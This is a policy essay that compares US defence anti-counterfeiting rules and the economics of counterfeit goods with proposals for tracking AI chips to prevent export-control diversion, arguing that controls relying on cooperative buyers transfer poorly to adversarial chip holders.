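# Anti-counterfeiting rules as a model for tracking AI chips: cooperative buyers and adversarial holders

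## Background: controls on counterfeit parts and rules for tracking AI chips

Anti-counterfeiting controls for electronic parts are the purchasing rules, tests, records and reports that manufacturers and government agencies use to keep fake components out of the equipment they build and operate. Tracking rules for AI chips, a newer idea, would let a government or manufacturer find out where a powerful processor has gone after its sale. In both cases, someone has to establish a fact about a component that may have passed through many hands. That party, whether an inspector, a regulator, a manufacturer or a treaty body, is the verifier. The holder is whoever physically possesses the chip after its sale, whether or not the records name them as its owner.

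The electronics industry has more than a decade of written practice in detecting counterfeit parts, so it is an obvious place to look for methods of tracking AI chips. But it has mostly worked with cooperative buyers, who are harmed by fakes and therefore gain when the verifier finds them. Rules for tracking AI chips may have to deal with adversarial holders, who gain when the verifier reaches a false conclusion.

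### What makes a part counterfeit

*Anti-Counterfeit Techniques*, a 2013 engineering survey by Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor, sorts counterfeit parts into seven types. The two most common, recycled and remarked parts, start as genuine products. A recycled part comes from discarded equipment and is sold as new, although it is worn from use and sometimes has hidden damage from the heat, washing and sanding involved in its removal. To make a remarked part, the counterfeiter strips off the original printing, resurfaces the package and prints a better grade or a different lot code, so that a commercial chip sells for the price of a military one. Citing reports of the time, Guin and colleagues say these two types made up over 80% of reported counterfeits. The figure is old and covers only counterfeits that someone found and reported.

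Other types start in the factory or the design office. Overproduced parts are those that a foundry or packaging company makes beyond its contract and sells itself, often without full testing. Out-of-specification parts failed the manufacturer's tests and should have been destroyed or downgraded. Cloned parts are copies made by reverse engineering or from stolen designs. A part with forged documentation may look ordinary, but its certificates or test records are false or belong to another lot, and if the design is old, the manufacturer may no longer have the records needed to check them. Tampered parts have been deliberately altered, for instance to shut the chip down at a critical moment or to give an outsider access.

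The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's purchasing rulebook, has its own definition of a counterfeit in the clause *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023). It defines a counterfeit as an unlawful or unauthorised reproduction, substitution or alteration that somebody has "knowingly mismarked, misidentified, or otherwise misrepresented" as an authentic, unmodified part. This includes used parts sold as new and parts with false serial numbers or date codes.

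Under this definition, a part is counterfeit only if someone lies about the part itself. The main worry with AI chips, however, is diversion, which means moving a genuine chip to a place or user for which it was not authorised. A diverted chip can be exactly what its markings indicate, down to the serial number, so a laboratory test confirming this would not reveal the diversion. The nearest thing to a counterfeit in chip tracking is a decoy, an object shown to the verifier in place of the chip that should be there.

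### The US defence rules

After a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on counterfeit parts in the military supply chain, Congress set controls in section 818 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2012, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 112–81* (2011). The conference report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2012* (2011), contains the full text. Section 818 makes the larger defence contractors responsible for detecting and avoiding counterfeits in what they supply, and for the cost of fixing any problems that result. It requires the Pentagon and its contractors to buy from manufacturers, authorised dealers or other trusted suppliers whenever possible. Anyone in the contracting chain who has reason to suspect a counterfeit must report it in writing within 60 days, and a firm cannot be held civilly liable for reporting if it made a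 reasonable effort to establish the facts.

Parts of section 818 deal with customs enforcement and traffickers rather than buyers. The section requires the Department of Homeland Security to target risky imports of electronic parts for closer inspection. It temporarily allowed customs officers to share photographs and unredacted samples of suspected fakes with the trademark's owner. It also made trafficking in counterfeit military goods an offence punishable by up to 20 years in prison for an individual's first conviction, compared with 10 for ordinary counterfeit goods.

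The Pentagon turned the contractors' duties into regulations in stages, beginning with the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2014) rule of 6 May 2014. Requirements on where to buy parts followed on 2 August 2016, as The National Law Review's *Cross Your Heart and Hope to Die* (2016) recounts. Of the two main contract clauses now in force, one requires contractors to run a system for detecting and avoiding counterfeits, and the other governs their sources of parts. Together they contain the four controls most relevant to the comparison with AI chips.

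**Buying from authorised sources.** If a part is in production or in stock, the contractor must buy it from the original manufacturer, a supplier the manufacturer has authorised, or a supplier that buys only from those two. If the part is out of production and those sources have none in stock, the contractor may use a supplier it has vetted against industry standards, provided it takes responsibility for whatever that supplier delivers. If neither option is available, or the contractor cannot confirm that a part is new and has never been mixed with used stock, it must notify the government's contracting officer and authenticate the part, which means establishing that it is the item, or the kind of item, it is said to be.

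**Inspection and testing.** Inspection methods range from looking at the package to using X-rays and electron microscopes, and Guin and colleagues describe the cost and time of full testing as a serious obstacle. The detection clause therefore lets contractors choose tests according to risk. They are to weigh the probability of receiving a counterfeit (*p*), the probability that the test will detect it (*d*), and the harm if it is installed (*L*). The clause gives no formula, but the expected loss that remains after testing is roughly *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, and a sensible buyer spends more on testing where that product is large. Much of the harm falls on the buyer or the buyer's customer, and the buyer runs the test or picks the laboratory, so no one involved in the testing has a reason to make *d* small.

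**Traceability.** Contractors that are neither the manufacturer nor an authorised supplier must have a way to track a part from its original manufacturer to its acceptance by the government. The record of every party that has held the part is called a chain of custody. If the record has a gap, testing must make up for it. The required record ends at acceptance because the part has then reached the customer the rules protect.

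**Reporting to a shared database.** Contractors must report suspect parts to the contracting officer and to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), a system through which agencies and companies warn one another about bad parts. Under the clause, a part is suspect when credible evidence, such as a visual inspection, gives reasonable doubt that it is authentic. The contractor must quarantine suspect parts and may not return them to the seller until they are shown to be authentic, which keeps the seller from reselling a fake to another firm. Contractors must also check GIDEP reports before they buy.

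The procurement overhaul of 2025 and 2026 did not change the substance of the clauses. The text in force since 1 February 2026 is in the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, which reprints both clauses in their January 2023 wording. Such deviations are technically temporary exceptions to the DFARS, as the law firm Miles & Stockbridge explains in *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'*. On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon wrote to contractors to ask what they would change in the permanent version, according to Jackson Lewis' *DoD Seeks Contractors' Input on Major Defense FAR Supplement Overhaul*.

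A less visible change, to the thresholds for the federal Cost Accounting Standards, may matter more. The detection clause binds only contractors subject to those standards and their subcontractors, and the Pentagon leaves it out of contracts set aside for small businesses. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* reports that section 1806 of the new act raises the thresholds at which the standards apply. Fewer firms should therefore have to maintain a detection system, even though the clause's wording has not changed. The clause on sources has no such threshold.

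### AI chips and the rules on where they may go

An AI chip is a processor built to do the large amount of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar processors, and the ones that concern governments are installed by the thousand in data centres.

Governments restrict AI chips because the same hardware has civilian and military uses. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists cyberattacks, biological weapons design and mass surveillance among the uses that worry US policymakers, and cites China's rapid progress in AI as a reason to consider further controls. The United States imposed sweeping restrictions on exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened them and extended the licence requirement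 to dozens of other countries that it suspected of passing chips on. By December 2024 it had widened the controls again to cover chips using advanced high-bandwidth memory. The purpose was to limit who can assemble enough computing power to build the most capable AI systems. Chips are convenient to control for this purpose because they are physical objects that have to cross borders.

According to CNAS, exporters and the Commerce Department had no reliable way to know who held a chip once it had left the country. Exporters checked their customers against the Entity List, an official list of barred organisations, but investigators may need years to expose and list a shell company that takes days to set up. CNAS also says that honest customers suffer, because an agency that cannot tell one holder from another has to restrict whole categories of chips and countries. It has to keep widening those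 categories because better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the hardware needed for any given capability.

To fill that gap, a tracking rule would have to establish which chip is being checked, where it is, and who holds it. Knowing one of these does not establish the others. A verifier may be certain of a chip's identity without knowing where the chip was measured. Several technical proposals and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, aim at location verification, which means establishing that an identified chip is within a stated area at a stated time. But a chip in an approved country can still be held by a front company, and an accurate ownership record does not show whether the chips have been moved.

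Counterfeit controls deal almost entirely with a part's identity. A buyer checking a suspect capacitor already has it, so its location and holder are known. The sources clause requires records only up to delivery, which is about where a tracking rule for AI chips would have to begin.

AI chips have one advantage over the discontinued components that take up much of the effort in the defence rules. AI chip makers bring out new designs every year or two and could include circuitry that helps to identify the chip later. Guin and colleagues distinguish obsolete parts, parts still in production to a fixed design, and new parts still being designed. Designers can freely add such circuitry only to new parts.

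### The argument step by step

The case against copying counterfeit controls straight into chip tracking has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Counterfeit controls depend on work done by buyers.
2. Buyers do that work because fakes harm them.
3. The holder of a tracked AI chip may gain from evasion.
4. So controls that rely on the holder's help do not carry over unchanged, while those that do not rely on it may.

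Under the two clauses, buyers do most of the work. The contractor chooses the supplier, runs the tests, keeps the records, quarantines the suspect part and writes the report, while the government mostly reviews the contractor's system. Firms also pass work down the supply chain. In its *Quality Notice* (2026), sent to suppliers that April, BAE Systems tells them to contain affected material in their own facilities and to stop using the parts if the company or a GIDEP alert directs it. Section 818 also includes some controls that don't require the buyer to act, namely import targeting, help from trademark owners and criminal penalties.

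The claim about motive is less certain. A firm that installs a counterfeit part may face a failed product and an angry customer, so it has good reason to check. But Guin and colleagues also consider that a system integrator may be dishonest and use cheap counterfeits to increase profit. And a legislature that fully trusted buyers' self-interest would have had little need to make contractors pay for counterfeits or to set a deadline for reporting them. A defence contractor buys from its suppliers and sells to the Pentagon, and its interests in those two roles can conflict.

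A holder of AI chips may gain from evasion. CNAS relays a reported case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian front company to buy 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, put them in a data centre in Malaysia for inspectors to see, and then sent them to China. An inspector could have correctly authenticated every chip on the day of the visit without learning that they would later go to China. This premise requires only that some holders behave like this and that the verifier cannot identify them in advance. Most holders probably have nothing to hide.

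The conclusion sorts controls by whose honesty they depend on, which can differ even when the technology is the same. For example, a test might compare a chip's physical characteristics with the manufacturer's records. If the holder selects the chip, runs the test and sends in the result, the verifier is relying almost entirely on the holder's honesty. The test is much better evidence when the verifier picks the chip and operates the instrument. The conclusion ends on "may" because a control can fail even if it doesn't need the holder's help. The holder still has the chip and as much time and equipment as it can afford, and CNAS warns that commercial hardware security features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

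## When a buyer's interest matches the inspector's

Whether a buyer helps to catch counterfeits depends largely on whether the seller has fooled them. A firm that pays for new parts and gets worn-out ones wants the fraud exposed, while someone who knowingly buys a fake watch because it costs much less than a real one would rather nobody looked closely. Economists call counterfeiting deceptive when the buyer believes the fake is genuine, and non-deceptive when the buyer knows it is fake. The controls on electronic parts rely on cooperative buyers, who are found where the counterfeiting is deceptive.

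### Two models of counterfeiting

Both terms go back to two papers by the Princeton economists Grossman and Shapiro. One of them, *Counterfeit-Product Trade* (1986), models deceptive counterfeiting in a market for blue jeans. Home firms make good jeans and sell them under their own trademarks, while foreign firms can make only basic ones. Shoppers cannot tell the two apart until they have worn them. A foreign firm can therefore label its jeans honestly and sell them cheaply, or it can copy a home brand's label, charge the brand's price and risk having customs confiscate the shipment.

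The shoppers know that this goes on, so they expect some share *q* of the jeans with a given label to be fake. If a genuine pair is worth *G* to a shopper and a fake pair *F*, a pair with the label is worth (1 − *q*)*G* + *qF* before the shopper knows which it is. With made-up values of $60 and $20 and one fake in ten, that comes to $56. A shopper who turns out to have a fake has paid the full price for a $20 pair, and would have been better off if someone had caught the fake before the sale.

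The brand suffers too, because a shopper with bad jeans may blame the company whose name is on them. In the model, shoppers guard against this mistake by comparing their experiences. If more of them than expected have had bad jeans from one brand, they conclude that the company itself has cut quality, and they stop buying from it. The GIDEP database similarly pools reports of bad electronic parts.

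In the model, though, customs agents rather than shoppers do the inspecting, using samples that the trademark owners supply. If customs opens a fraction *b* of packages and recognises a fraction *f* of the fakes inside, a counterfeiter charging price *P* for a pair of jeans can expect to earn *P*(1 − *bf*) per pair. At a price of $50, opening one package in ten and spotting half the fakes cuts expected revenue to $47.50, while opening four in ten cuts it to $40. Counterfeiters whose costs exceed their expected revenue leave the market.

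More inspection therefore means fewer fakes, which helps the deceived shoppers. But Grossman and Shapiro found that the country as a whole can end up worse off, even if inspection costs nothing. Brands respond to stricter border inspection by raising quality and price, sometimes beyond what the extra quality is worth, and the shoppers who still get fakes lose more on each one.

Grossman and Shapiro's companion paper two months later, *Foreign Counterfeiting of Status Goods* (1986), uses watches instead of jeans, and its shoppers know when they are buying a fake. They can tell by looking closely at the watch or noticing where it is sold. They buy the fake for the name on the dial, which fools people who see them wearing it. Customers who care most about quality buy the genuine watch, those who care least buy an unbranded one, and those in between buy the fake. The fakes harm owners of the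 genuine watch, because its label loses prestige as more people wear it.

Enforcement now works against the person holding the fake. If a fake costs *k* to make and the authorities seize a fraction *φ* of them, competition sets its price at *k*/(1 − *φ*), because sellers have to recover the cost of the seized watches from the ones they sell. A fake that costs $20 to make sells for $25 when the authorities seize one in five. The buyer pays the extra $5, like a tax. Tougher enforcement pushes some buyers towards genuine or unbranded watches, which helps to restore the label's prestige, but it also destroys goods that people wanted and had paid for. Grossman and Shapiro could not say in general which effect is larger, but they found that a small tariff on all low-quality imports, which doesn't require anyone to identify a fake, always helps.

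The economist Dean Baker argued in a blog post that a deceived buyer "can be expected to cooperate" with a crackdown because the seller has cheated them. He saw no reason to expect help from a buyer who knew what they were getting, since that buyer got what they paid for and benefits from the sale, as the seller does. This fits a later model in *Combating Strategic Counterfeiters in Licit and Illicit Supply Chains* (Cho, Fang and Tayur, 2015), in which deceptive fakes leave consumers worse off than a market with no fakes, while non-deceptive ones leave them better off. That calculation leaves out wider effects such as crime and lost innovation.

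Whether buyers can recognise a fake also affects which countermeasures work. Cho and colleagues compare Chinese shoemakers, whose customers could easily spot fakes, with a Scotch whisky company in Thailand, whose customers could not. The shoemakers beat the fakes by making better shoes. When the whisky company improved its product, it attracted more counterfeiters, because drinkers paid full price for fakes and a better whisky made the label more valuable to copy. At the peak of the company's sales in 1988, fakes had taken 42% of its premium Scotch sales. It eventually brought the problem under control by monitoring its supply chain and identifying the distributors who were selling the fakes.

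Those distributors knew what they were buying, but the drinkers at the end of the chain did not. The same bottle could be a non-deceptive counterfeit in one sale and a deceptive one in the next, so the terms describe sales rather than objects. Grossman and Shapiro allow for something similar in a footnote, where some people buy a fake by mistake and others buy the same fake on purpose. Counterfeit electronic parts would change status in the same way if they passed through the dishonest system integrator that Guin and colleagues describe. Ghadge, Duck and colleagues (2021) note in *Deceptive counterfeit risk in global supply chains* that to threaten industrial supply chains, a counterfeiter must make a convincing copy and also get it into the chain undetected. A willing accomplice partway along the chain makes the second step much easier.

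### When a buyer will pay for a test

Being harmed by fakes gives a buyer a reason to test, but the test still has to be worth its price. Let *q* again be the share of fakes, *L* the loss to the buyer from installing one undetected, and *c* the cost of testing a part. A reliable test saves the buyer *qL* on average, so a buyer who is thinking only about money will test when

*qL* > *c*.

Suppose 2% of parts are fake, an undetected fake costs $50,000 and a test costs $300. The expected loss on an untested part is 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000, so testing pays. It would stop paying if the share of fakes fell below 0.6%, or if the test caught fewer than 30% of them.

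Quality engineers have long used the same rule for ordinary defects. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the version that the statistician W. Edwards Deming popularised, which divides the cost of inspecting a part by the cost of repairing the product that a bad part spoils. Under this rule, the buyer inspects every part if the defective share is higher than that ratio and no parts if it is lower. In one of Deming's examples, a television manufacturer paid 30 cents to test each integrated circuit, and a bad one cost $30 to put right. Testing would have made sense if more than 1% of the circuits were bad, but only 0.015% were, so the company was wasting nearly 30 cents a circuit, or almost $18 on a television with 60 of them. A buyer who dislikes bad parts as much as an inspector does may therefore still be right not to test for them.

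In practice, both *L* and *q* are hard to pin down. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" but notes that most of the cost of a bad part is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. The cost also grows the further the part travels before anyone notices the defect. A part that fails in a customer's hands does more harm than one that holds up an assembly line.

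As for *q*, Deming's rule assumes that the supplier's process is stable. Papadakis, an engineer who tested the rule against manufacturing cases, calls it a critical assumption that the inspector receives no batches made while the process was out of control. A counterfeiter has no reason to meet that assumption. Semiconductor Engineering's *New And Innovative Supply Chain Threats Emerging* describes a reel of components that someone had repacked with genuine parts at the front and fakes scattered through the rest. A buyer who sampled only the front of that reel would have estimated *q* as zero.

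Buyers' caution depends on the share of fakes they expect, and many expect none. Cho and colleagues surveyed 166 consumers about alcohol, car parts, medicines, and food and drink. Even when buying from a legitimate shop, 51% of respondents in China considered that a product might be fake, compared with 4% in the United States. The survey was small, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many people whom a fake would harm never think to look for one. In the paper's model, when no buyers are on guard, the counterfeiter makes the worst product that will still pass as genuine when sold. A warning can make such buyers useful to the verifier, but it would have no effect on someone who already knows the product is fake.

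### When someone else bears the loss

The condition counts only the buyer's own loss, and buyers often bear only part of the damage. Suppose the buyer in the $1,000 example can pass nine-tenths of the loss on to a customer. The buyer's share is then $100, less than the $300 cost of the test, so the buyer skips it, even though testing would leave buyer and customer together $700 better off per part on average. With these figures, the buyer has to bear at least 30% of the loss for testing to be worth its cost to them.

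Cho and colleagues describe US prosecutions of doctors and distributors over unapproved cancer drugs, including fake versions of Avastin. The doctors bought the drugs at a discount, billed patients and insurers the usual price, and kept the difference. Most of the harm from a bad dose would fall on the patient. Making tests cheaper would not have helped much, because testing the drugs would have threatened the doctors' margin.

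The Pentagon faced a milder version of this problem. Under some defence contracts the government reimburses the contractor's costs, so a contractor that can bill for replacing counterfeit parts has little of its own money at stake. Washington Technology's *Final rule released for battling counterfeit parts* (2014) reports that a rule issued that May barred contractors from claiming those costs. The rule puts the testing condition's *L* back on the firm that decides whether to test.

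The current cost rule, *Costs related to counterfeit electronic parts and suspect counterfeit electronic parts*, still bars contractors from charging the government for counterfeit parts and any rework, but it makes an exception for those that meet certain conditions, including having a working system to detect and avoid counterfeits. Congress changed the terms of the exception in 2015, and the Department of Defense's *Costs Related to Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2016) put the change into effect in August 2016. The exception gives firms a reason to build a detection system. Once a firm qualifies, though, it has less to lose from any one fake that gets through, so it has less reason to pay for an extra test in a doubtful case.

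Some buyers lose nothing from a fake, so *L* is zero and they have no reason to pay for testing, though they may not mind if someone else does. For a buyer who wants the fake, *L* is negative, because they would lose it if it were discovered. That buyer would turn down a free test and might pay to avoid one. A verifier can win over an indifferent buyer by covering the cost of the test, but that offer won't persuade a buyer who is better off without a correct result.

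### Luxury goods: customers who come back for more

Baker's argument relies on knowing buyers being fairly common and not usually regretting the purchase. *The Demand for Counterfeits*, a recent study in *Marketing Science*, suggests that both are true. It uses records of millions of orders that US customers placed with foreign sellers on a shopping platform known for designer copies. The orders went to 24,721 ZIP codes, which together contain about 94% of the US population. Demand was highest in areas with many households earning either under $15,000 or over $150,000 a year, and lowest where middle incomes dominated. The pattern was the same for one-time and repeat buyers.

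The data do not record what each customer believed, but the prices make it very likely that customers knew they were buying fakes. Half of the listings cost less than about $44, on a site where the brands included Hermès and Chanel. Customers also placed repeat orders, which people who felt cheated would be unlikely to do. The pattern was strongest among the most expensive listings, those above about $87, which suggests that many buyers will pay extra for a better fake. The study infers the effect of income from the make-up of ZIP codes, not from data on individual buyers, so the income pattern is less certain than the demand itself.

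Buying a counterfeit for personal use is not a crime in the United States, but many people disapprove of it. In a 2021 survey of 1,000 US adults cited by the study, 61% rejected the idea that it is a victimless crime. Disapproval may keep some people from buying, and the study suggests that this could explain the dip in the middle of the income range. But declining to buy a counterfeit requires much less of a customer than inspecting a handbag and reporting the seller.

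Brands therefore target the supply, which requires nothing of the customer. They sue the platform, which has also appeared for years on the US Trade Representative's list of notorious markets. A more unusual recent proposal is to hire the counterfeiters. In *Converting Counterfeiters in Emerging Markets to Authorized Suppliers*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2024) model when a brand could turn a maker of "super fakes", copies good enough that the brand might want to use the factory, into an authorised supplier.

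### Printer cartridges: a check that does not need the customer

Printer manufacturers have a similar problem and a more direct way to deal with it. HP sells its printers at a loss and makes its profit on ink, according to Futurum Group's *Despite Customer Anger, HP Stands by Its Cartridge Authentication System*. Other companies sell cheaper cartridges that fit HP's printers. When these are sold openly under another company's name, they are not counterfeits in the trademark sense, and the customers who buy them have not been deceived. Some customers pay full price for a fake with HP's name on it, and they might welcome a way to detect it. The manufacturer needs a check that works on both groups of customers.

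Manufacturers solve this by having the printer do the checking. They put a chip in each cartridge, and the printer reads it to confirm that the cartridge is official, according to EEJournal. This happens whether or not the customer wants it to, and a cartridge that fails the check won't work in that printer. HP calls its version Dynamic Security and says it may block cartridges without HP chips or circuitry. HP's software updates can also change which cartridges a printer accepts after the customer has bought it.

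Customer complaints and lawsuits have not made HP give up its ink-blocking system. Fortune (2016) reported that an HP update had left people unable to print, and that HP responded to the outcry by promising an optional update to remove the block. HP later brought the blocking back. An update in November 2020 led to a lawsuit that HP settled without admitting wrongdoing or paying the affected customers, PC Gamer reported. In another case, filed in January 2024, printer owners argued that they had never agreed to buy only HP ink. IT Brew (2024), which covered that case, put the cost of an earlier class-action settlement at more than $1.3 million. On 29 January 2026, HP released an update that extended the blocking across at least 11 printer models, according to Landes in *HP's Ink-Blocking Firmware May Violate Global Sustainability Rules (And Cost You More)*.

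The serious technical opposition comes from rival cartridge makers. Scott Best of Rambus, a company that sells security chip designs, told Semiconductor Engineering that taking apart a competitor's security chip and producing a working copy costs about $10 million and takes 50 people a couple of years. He said a successful copy brings in about $100 million a year in a $70 billion market for printer supplies. These are one executive's round numbers, and Rambus has an interest in making the threat sound large. If they are roughly right, sales from a working copy match its development cost in a little over five weeks. Even after the cost of making and selling the cartridges, the project could pay for itself within a year or so.

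On those figures, a cartridge chip is unlikely to keep imitators out permanently, and the industry does not seem to expect it to. Rambus' *Anti-Counterfeiting IP* describes the aim for products such as printer supplies as extending the "time to clone". Each extra year it takes to develop a copy costs the imitator up to $100 million in sales. Imitators have adapted. Semiconductor Engineering's *Compromising Printers Via Malicious Third-Party Cartridges* notes that third-party cartridges contain chips designed to be reprogrammed, so they keep working after the manufacturer updates the printer. Customers' opinions have little effect on either side, and both have to keep spending to hold their positions.

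### Which precedent applies to AI chips

Anti-counterfeiting efforts already deal with both buyers who want inspections to succeed and buyers who would rather they failed. The Pentagon wrote its rules for electronic parts mainly for the first group. Luxury brands and printer manufacturers could not count on their customers' help, so they targeted the supply or built the check into the product.

A company that buys an AI chip may belong to both groups, depending on what the verifier wants to know. It usually wants to be sure the chip is new, genuine and of the grade it paid for, so the methods used for electronic parts should work well for checking those things. But an honest company loses nothing directly if somebody else's chips end up in a forbidden country, so its *L* for diversion is close to zero. A front company that bought its chips to send them there has a negative *L*, like the customer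 who wanted the fake watch.

For that second question, the printer cartridge is the closer precedent, though imperfect. It shows that a manufacturer can run a check for years against the wishes of millions of customers. But most of those customers stood to save only the price difference on a cartridge, and they bought a compatible one or went to court. They had no data centre full of chips to hide and no reason to spend millions of dollars defeating the check themselves.

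## How far buyers of electronic parts cooperate in practice

Defence contractors should be among the most cooperative buyers, so their behaviour is a good test of whether buyers share the inspector's interest.

An inspector would like a buyer to refuse fakes before paying for them, test doubtful parts at its own expense, and tell others when it finds a fake. Refusing benefits the buyer most directly, because it keeps its money. Testing is worthwhile for the buyer only when the test costs less than the expected loss. A warning mostly protects other firms, some of them competitors, and the named supplier may sue. This suggests that buyers will cooperate most in refusing fakes and least in warning others, and the American evidence largely supports this.

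### Refusing fakes before paying

In *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, describes going undercover to see what a buyer encounters on the open market. Investigators set up a company with an invented owner, staff and website, and applied to join three internet platforms where vendors sell military-grade parts. Two platforms let the company in, and none of the three contacted its references. When the investigators asked for quotes, 396 vendors replied, 334 of them in China.

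Investigators bought 16 parts from 13 Chinese vendors. Seven orders were for real part numbers that were obsolete or rare, and five were for real ones with date codes later than the last production run. An independent laboratory examined these 12 parts and classed every one as a suspect counterfeit, the strongest term it uses. Vendors also filled the other four orders, which were for part numbers that did not exist.

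Sixteen purchases cannot show how common fakes are, as GAO warned. The investigators also shopped less carefully than a good purchasing department would, taking the first workable offer among the cheapest. A firm that knew when production had ended would have been suspicious of the impossible date codes before ordering. But the vendors and platforms filtered out nothing, so a real buyer would have had to reject every suspect offer itself.

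For *Counterfeit Parts* (2016), GAO auditors spoke to seven large contractors, five of which they chose for the value of their contracts. All seven had systems for avoiding counterfeits. They checked GIDEP, the shared database of bad parts, weighed the risk of each purchase and cut down their lists of approved sources. At least three had begun doing so before the Pentagon's regulations required it, which is good evidence that firms avoid fakes for their own reasons. But these are some of the biggest companies in the business, and smaller suppliers may be less careful.

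A contractor can refuse only the sellers it deals with. *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2012), the transcript of a November 2011 hearing, records Senator Carl Levin tracing a batch of suspect transistors that ended up in night-vision equipment for a Navy helicopter. A company in Shenzhen sold the transistors to a British distributor, which sold them to a firm in California, which sold them to one in Massachusetts. The Massachusetts firm sent them to a recycler as scrap, among 72 pounds of surplus stock. Because they seemed to be in their original packaging, the recycler sold them as new to a subcontractor in Texas, which built them into filters for the defence company Raytheon. Raytheon bought finished filters, so it had no chance to refuse the Shenzhen company.

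Other buyers take a risk they might have avoided. ERAI is a private company that collects reports of suspect parts from the electronics industry. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* found that 36% of the parts reported to ERAI that year were still active products. In principle, buyers could have ordered these through authorised channels, although some had long delivery times. A firm with an idle production line may prefer to buy on the open market rather than accept a wait that can last months.

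### Testing at the buyer's own expense

Before the hearing, the committee asked a number of large contractors and some of their testing companies to list the suspected counterfeits they had found in 2009 and 2010. They listed about 1,800 cases covering a million individual parts, so they must have been looking for suspect parts.

Even so, luck played a large part in the cases that Levin described in detail. L-3 Communications discovered a counterfeit memory chip in its cockpit displays in November 2010, after a part failed on an aircraft in service. By then it had put the chips into more than 500 displays. In December 2009 an ice detector failed on Boeing's flight line because a chip had fallen out of its socket. BAE Systems, which made the detector, found that this chip and dozens of others from the same lot were used parts made to look new. Raytheon didn't know about its suspect transistors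 until the committee told it. Tests on arrival caught none of these fakes. Levin was arguing for new legislation, though, so he had little reason to describe fakes that firms had caught on arrival.

Some of the tests that buyers run are also too weak. Akhoundov reports that 24% of the suspect counterfeits in ERAI's 2025 figures had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one, so two in three of those with a recorded result had passed. The true proportion may be higher, because firms often leave successful tests out of their reports. A recycled chip can pass because it may work well for a time. The chipmaker Xilinx, whose products the counterfeiters had imitated in the ice detectors, told the committee that it may be almost impossible to predict how much longer such a device will last.

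An electrical test shows whether a part works, which is what a busy manufacturer is most likely to want to know. Checking whether the part is new requires other methods, such as close visual inspection or wiping the markings with solvent. Repair staff who handle parts may not know what to look for. When GAO examined the problem in 2010, several Pentagon officials said that the people who assembled and repaired equipment had no training in recognising counterfeits.

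Raytheon's vice president for supply chain operations told the committee that by the time the company had worked out how to test for the latest fakes, counterfeiters had found a way around the test. It is the seller who tries to defeat these tests, and the seller has to prepare the deception before handing the part over. The buyer can then keep the part, cut it open or send it to a better laboratory.

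### Telling others after finding a fake

A military standard once required contractors to take part in GIDEP, but the Pentagon cancelled the standard during a procurement reform in 1996. In GAO's *Defense Supplier Base* (2010), GIDEP's deputy manager said the system was not widely used to report suspected counterfeits. GAO studied 16 weapon systems, a sample that cannot represent the whole Defense Department, and asked officials and contractors why they did not report more.

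Officials repeatedly raised the fear of lawsuits and other legal consequences if they called a part a suspected counterfeit before anyone had proved it. They also worried about alerting a supplier whom criminal investigators were still watching. They complained that the warnings came late, too. GIDEP gave the supplier up to 15 days to respond before posting a report, and firms had often already spent 30 to 180 days gathering evidence. Other buyers could keep buying the same part in the meantime.

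The Pentagon's two main databases of defective parts had no code for counterfeits, so staff could record one only in a written description. An Air Force official who searched one of the databases found that three of more than 94,000 entries discussed counterfeits.

A survey of the wider industry found much the same reticence. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010) concluded that organisations generally discussed counterfeits only internally and, to a lesser extent, with their customers and immediate suppliers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Counterfeit Military Parts?*, 39% of the 387 companies and Pentagon organisations in the survey had come across counterfeits, and the number of incidents rose from 3,868 in 2005 to more than 9,300 in 2008.

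The Senate inquiry allows a rough estimate of the share of suspected counterfeits that went unreported. AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012) says that GIDEP received only 271 reports of suspected counterfeits in the two years that produced the committee's 1,800 cases. If each report had covered a different one of those cases, 85% of them would have gone unreported. The real share could be lower, because one report may cover several cases, or higher, because the committee had questioned only part of the industry and some of the 271 reports must have come from the rest.

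Firms were slow to tell even their own customers. L-3 waited about ten months to inform the Air Force that its aircraft contained the counterfeit memory chips. Defense Daily reports that it did so the day before committee staff were due to meet the Air Force office in charge of the aircraft. BAE told Boeing about the ice detectors within about a month of the failure and recommended replacing the parts. Boeing then took 19 months to tell the Navy, and did so only after the committee asked about it. Seven detectors with suspect chips had also gone into commercial 737s.

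BAE and Boeing had both received the same bad chips, and neither wanted them. But a contractor that warns its customer also admits that it delivered a faulty product. BAE still gave prompt notice, but Boeing delayed, so an inspector can't count on contractors to give warning promptly.

### What the fall in reports means

Reports of suspected counterfeits rose after Congress took an interest, then fell. GAO counted 526 in GIDEP for fiscal years 2011 to 2015, most of them from the first two years. Livingston (2013), an engineer at BAE Systems, calculated in *Counterfeit Part Reporting Trends* that if reports kept arriving at the rate of January to July 2013, that year's total would be half that of 2011.

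Contractors and defence agencies told GAO that reports fell partly because they were encountering fewer counterfeits, having become stricter about which independent distributors they used. The early figures were also unusually high because congressional attention had prompted firms to search their existing stock, where they found counterfeits they had previously missed. In addition, for a short period beginning in late 2010, GIDEP let firms report a part without naming its supplier. Distributors in particular used this option, and most of them reported little afterwards.

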